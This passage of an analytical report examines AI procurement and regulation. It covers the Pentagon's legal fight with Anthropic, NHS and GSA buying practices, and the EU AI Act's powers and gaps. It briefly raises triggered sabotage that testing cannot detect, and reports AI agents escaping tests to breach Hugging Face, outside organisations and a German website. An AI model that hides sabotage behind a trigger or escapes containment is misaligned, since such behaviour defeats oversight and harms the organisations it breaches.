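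Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test every new version before approving it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would be insufficient. This is a good objection to the government's case as it stood. Such tests can show fairly reliably how often Claude refuses ordinary military tasks, but they cannot rule out deliberate sabotage, because a model could behave normally on 10,000 test prompts and misbehave only when given a phrase that none of them contains. The same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box".

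The remaining ground for the designation was trust. In the Pentagon's memorandum, an official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, the same official emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Judge Lin concluded that the designation's real purpose was to make an example of a critic.

The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to the Pentagon's practical worries. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance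 the competing risks".

The California record makes both incidents look less serious. The one refusal it describes in detail involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection. Still, a commander has a legitimate reason to want clearer terms after hearing that a supplier is asking questions during an operation.

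At a hearing in May, two of the three judges had also stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability alone justified exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company it fell out with. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 13 October request for the full court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

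In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, but Judge Lin rejected the attempt to extend the punishment to civilian agencies and to contractors' unrelated business.

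### Who should decide what a model is for

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, the military's options would depend on whose software it was using. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor makes operations uncertain when it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. A Pentagon official said in court, for example, that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits but expected the military to call the company for permission in real time, which would be unworkable with a missile in the air.

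Anthropic argued partly on engineering grounds, telling the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. A manufacturer can state its product's limits, such as the weight a ladder can hold, without claiming authority over its customers, and it usually knows the product better than they do. Anthropic also argued that surveillance law had not kept pace with AI. AI can combine scattered records about millions of people in ways that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" may permit much more than legislators considered.

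Testing could settle only one of these two objections. The Pentagon's independent testing office, for example, could run realistic exercises to measure whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular weapon, if the office still has enough staff after Hegseth's cuts. Congress could decide by law how much surveillance of Americans is acceptable, and that law would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon, whoever ran them.

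The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggests. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The two sides disagree over whether the government may go beyond ending a contract and treat the refusal as a security threat. If it can, other suppliers will be more reluctant to warn customers that a product is unsafe for a certain use, and buyers need those warnings.

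The "any lawful use" clause removes a restriction that the Pentagon could not change alone. It does not require the Pentagon to build autonomous weapons or spy on anyone, and the Constitution and the laws of war still apply. The Pentagon's internal rules, including its directive on autonomous weapons, also still apply, but the Pentagon can change those itself. GSA's first draft would have had much the same effect for civilian agencies. GSA withdrew that language after companies had a chance to comment, but Hegseth's order gave them no such chance.

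### Conditions need people to check them

The Pentagon, whose security specialists test each new version of Claude, had more technical expertise than the NHS's buyers, but it used its bargaining power mainly to widen what it could do with the model. NHS England asked its suppliers for more safeguards, but left much of the checking to hospitals and practices that have little time or skill for it. So a long list of conditions is not good evidence that a buyer is careful, and a skilled buyer will not necessarily ask for safeguards.

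It is easier to give buyers expertise than motivation. NHS England could have every scribe on its registry write up the same few hundred recorded consultations, chosen to include a range of accents and background noise, and have clinicians count the errors. GSA and CAISI could do something similar for tools on USAi. One central test would cost far less than thousands of local ones, and a small practice could use the results without employing a data scientist. Each buyer would still need a short trial with its own staff and records, since a scribe that works well in a quiet clinic may perform poorly in an emergency department. Central testing might also delay new products or favour large suppliers that can wait for a result, so it makes most sense for tools that many organisations are about to buy.

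Ensuring that the buyer wants to enforce the terms is harder, because the people most at risk are seldom parties to the contract. A patient cannot enforce the terms between a practice and its software supplier, and someone under surveillance will probably never see the contract. The terms protect these people only as long as the buyer wants them to. The Pentagon had bought Claude with two such protections, but in autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to remove them.

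## The European Union: compulsory model evaluation and separate duties for users of AI

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires many safeguards by law, so neither a buyer nor a seller can drop them. The Act also offers a way to examine the objection that the results of state testing in the US and UK may change little only because testers there depend on developers' consent, and a developer can refuse access or ignore the findings. In the EU, a developer that does either now risks a fine.

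The Act has two sets of rules. The first covers general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it through its AI Office. The second covers uses the Act calls "high-risk", such as deciding who gets a loan, and national authorities enforce most of it.

### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026 the Commission also relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. Reuters reported on 11 May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity features, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not covered access to models. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

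Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before those powers. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means a danger that arises from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely, not the danger of many banks failing together. Under Article 51, a model normally falls into this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, explains that developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so officials should hear of it before the public does.

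The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself (European Commission, *Article 92*). Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

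*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access can include the model's trained parameters, its source code, and everything that the developer's own employees can reach. The European Commission sets the deadline and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which would keep the developer from learning the test questions and training the next version on them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

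The power to hold back a model, which CAISSI and AISI lack, fits the purpose better than the export controls the US used against Mythos 5. The Commission also covers a wider range of risks than CAISSI, because systemic risks can include dangers to public health and fundamental rights. The AI Office could in principle examine how a widely used model handles medical emergencies. But a developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to test a model before releasing it.

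### The first cases and the research exemption

The Commission first acted in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had entered three outside organisations. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reports that rogue OpenAI agents also took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents.

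OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A tester relying on voluntary cooperation would have had to work with only the first set of documents.

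On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its new powers took effect, the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction.

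The companies may have a good defence, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The wording of the exclusion gives both sides an argument. The exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions", and the agent breached a real company, Hugging Face. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which poorly describes an agent that got out by accident. The exclusion also ends once a model is on the market, so the Commission's case would be stronger if the escaped models were already on sale. There may also be a dispute about timing, because the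 breach happened in July, when the developers' duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can inspect a finished model, including its parameters, but cannot punish a company for a dangerous experiment during development, when AISI believes some risks emerge.

### Duties for high-risk uses

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) and Annex I cover systems that are, or are part of, products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Article 6(2) and Annex III cover systems intended for certain listed uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with its latest amendments.

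Before sale, Articles 9 to 15 require the vendor to manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, write instructions for customers, and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. After sale, the vendor must monitor the system under Article 72 and report serious incidents under Article 73, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination.

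Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. A bank must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide about them. It must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Under Article 27, a bank that scores borrowers must assess the effects on their fundamental rights before it first uses the system. Unlike the OCC's framework for US examiners, these duties are binding. Oversight can still be weak, because the Act sets no minimum time for a review. For example, a loan officer who has to check 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

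The European Commission's *Article 74* mostly gives enforcement to authorities that already oversee the industry. The national financial supervisor handles AI directly connected with a financial service, and *Recital 158* calls for insurers to be treated the same way. For AI in medical devices, enforcement falls to the authority that already polices those devices on the market. A country may choose a different authority if the two coordinate. The responsible authority can demand the vendor's documentation and training data, and can see the source code if those prove insufficient.

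| What the Act covers | Usual enforcer | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Loan scoring by banks | National bank supervisor | From 2 December 2027 |
| Pricing of individuals' life and health insurance | National insurance supervisor | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | National device authority | From 2 August 2028 |

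### How the omnibus delayed the second layer

The last three dates in the table used to be earlier. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both dates in Article 113. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. It also notes that the omnibus withdrew no duty already in force and added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material.

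The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up their authorities. These were fair reasons to wait, since a vendor can hardly prove that its system is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy. But the Commission's powers over models began on schedule, so for 16 months it can demand a model's parameters while no authority can use the Act's high-risk rules to ask whether a bank has tested the loan system built on that model. Ordinary bank supervision continues, and EU data protection law gives people some rights against fully automated decisions.

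Some systems will be exempt from the duties even after 2027. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market at the deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of that design, including those sold after the deadline. If a vendor sells a scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same design to 200 more banks in 2029 without meeting the new duties. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the scores fairer. Legislators set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, but none for those that only private companies use.

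### A loan application under both layers

Suppose that in 2028 a vendor launches a system that reads loan applicants' bank statements and estimates whether they will repay. The vendor built the system on another company's general-purpose model. A bank buys the system, and a few months later the other company updates its model. The new version performs poorly for applicants whose income varies from month to month.

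Each month the bank receives 9,000 applications from employees and 1,000 from self-employed people. It approves 70% of the employees both before and after the update. Its approval rate for self-employed applicants falls from 60% to 48%, so 120 fewer of them get loans each month. The overall approval rate falls only from 69% to 67.8%, a change that managers could easily attribute to the economy.

The developer had to test its model for systemic risks, which do not include misreading a decorator's bank statements. The vendor had to test the scoring system, but Article 43 lets vendors of loan-scoring systems assess themselves, so no outsider had to check the result before sale. The bank had to monitor the system in use, and it was the only one of the three with the applicants' records. It would have found the problem by comparing approval rates for different groups each month.

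The bank supervisor can inspect how the bank uses the system, and the AI Office can inspect the model. The Act is less clear about who supervises a vendor that is not a financial institution. If the model's developer had also built the scoring system, the AI Office would supervise the developer under the amended Article 75, but the bank's national supervisor would still oversee the bank's use of the system.

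These organisations have to share information to trace the fault from the bank to the model. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs, and the omnibus made failure to comply punishable by a fine. A good agreement would include notice of every update. A vendor can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if it thinks the developer has broken the Act. If the supervisor cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3), and the AI Office has 30 days to supply what is relevant. National supervisors of large euro-area banks should also send the European Central Bank any findings relevant to a bank's soundness.

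This chain has gaps. EU discrimination law mainly protects characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin and disability, not self-employment, so the vendor might reasonably conclude it has no serious incident to report. Forty banks in ten countries may also depend on the same model, and each supervisor would see only the banks in its own country. Article 74(11) allows joint investigations with the AI Office's support, but someone must first notice that the cases are connected. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to send its evaluation results to bank supervisors.

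The objection about voluntary access is therefore only partly right. Compulsory access would have overcome a developer's refusal, and the power to restrict a model lets regulators act on what evaluators find. But the AI Office could have examined every parameter of the updated model without finding this fault, because it did not have data on the bank's applicants or its approval rates.

### What stays outside

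Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. A European army could therefore use a system like Maven without any duty under the Act to test it, keep its logs or report a strike on a school. Legislators excluded these systems because EU countries remain responsible for their own national security and international law already governs the conduct of war. Because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for these purposes, the AI Office can still evaluate the civilian version of a commercial model that an army uses, but it has no authority over how targeting staff use the model.

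Several civilian uses also fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers the pricing of health insurance but does not mention claims, so it probably would not cover a private insurer's tool like nH Predict. Trading programs and agents that pay a bank's suppliers are also not listed. Systems that triage emergency patients are listed, but a general chatbot with no medical purpose is not covered by the device rules. Legislators used a list to spare harmless products from paperwork, and the Commission can add similar uses under Article 7. Insurance claims would be a sensible addition, given what happened to patients in the US.

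### The charge of duplication

Companies in regulated industries complain that they must satisfy two laws for one product. The maker of an AI heart monitor must already show under medical device law that the device is safe, and the AI Act adds a second set of requirements. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that legislators missed an expected agreement in April 2026 because they disagreed about Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. In the final text, they acknowledged that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. They also left AI in machinery mainly to the machinery law, which the Commission must amend to include equivalent protections.

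The European Parliament and Council reply that the Act complements product law by covering risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. A company can add the new checks to its existing safety procedures, and device makers can have both sets of requirements assessed together. Article 73 also reduces the overlap in incident reporting by limiting device makers' reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching requirement in the Act.

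This reply is more convincing for banks than for device makers. Device law is already meant to protect patients, so much of the second check may be redundant. Bank supervision is meant largely to keep banks solvent, and wrongly turning away 120 self-employed applicants a month does not put a bank in danger of failing. Without the Act's duties, the bank's supervisor would have less reason to ask about those rejections.

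Small vendors may still struggle to work out which authority regulates them, and one faulty system could require separate reports to financial, data protection and AI authorities. A shared incident form, which the first authority to receive it would pass on to the others, would remove some of that work without removing any tests.
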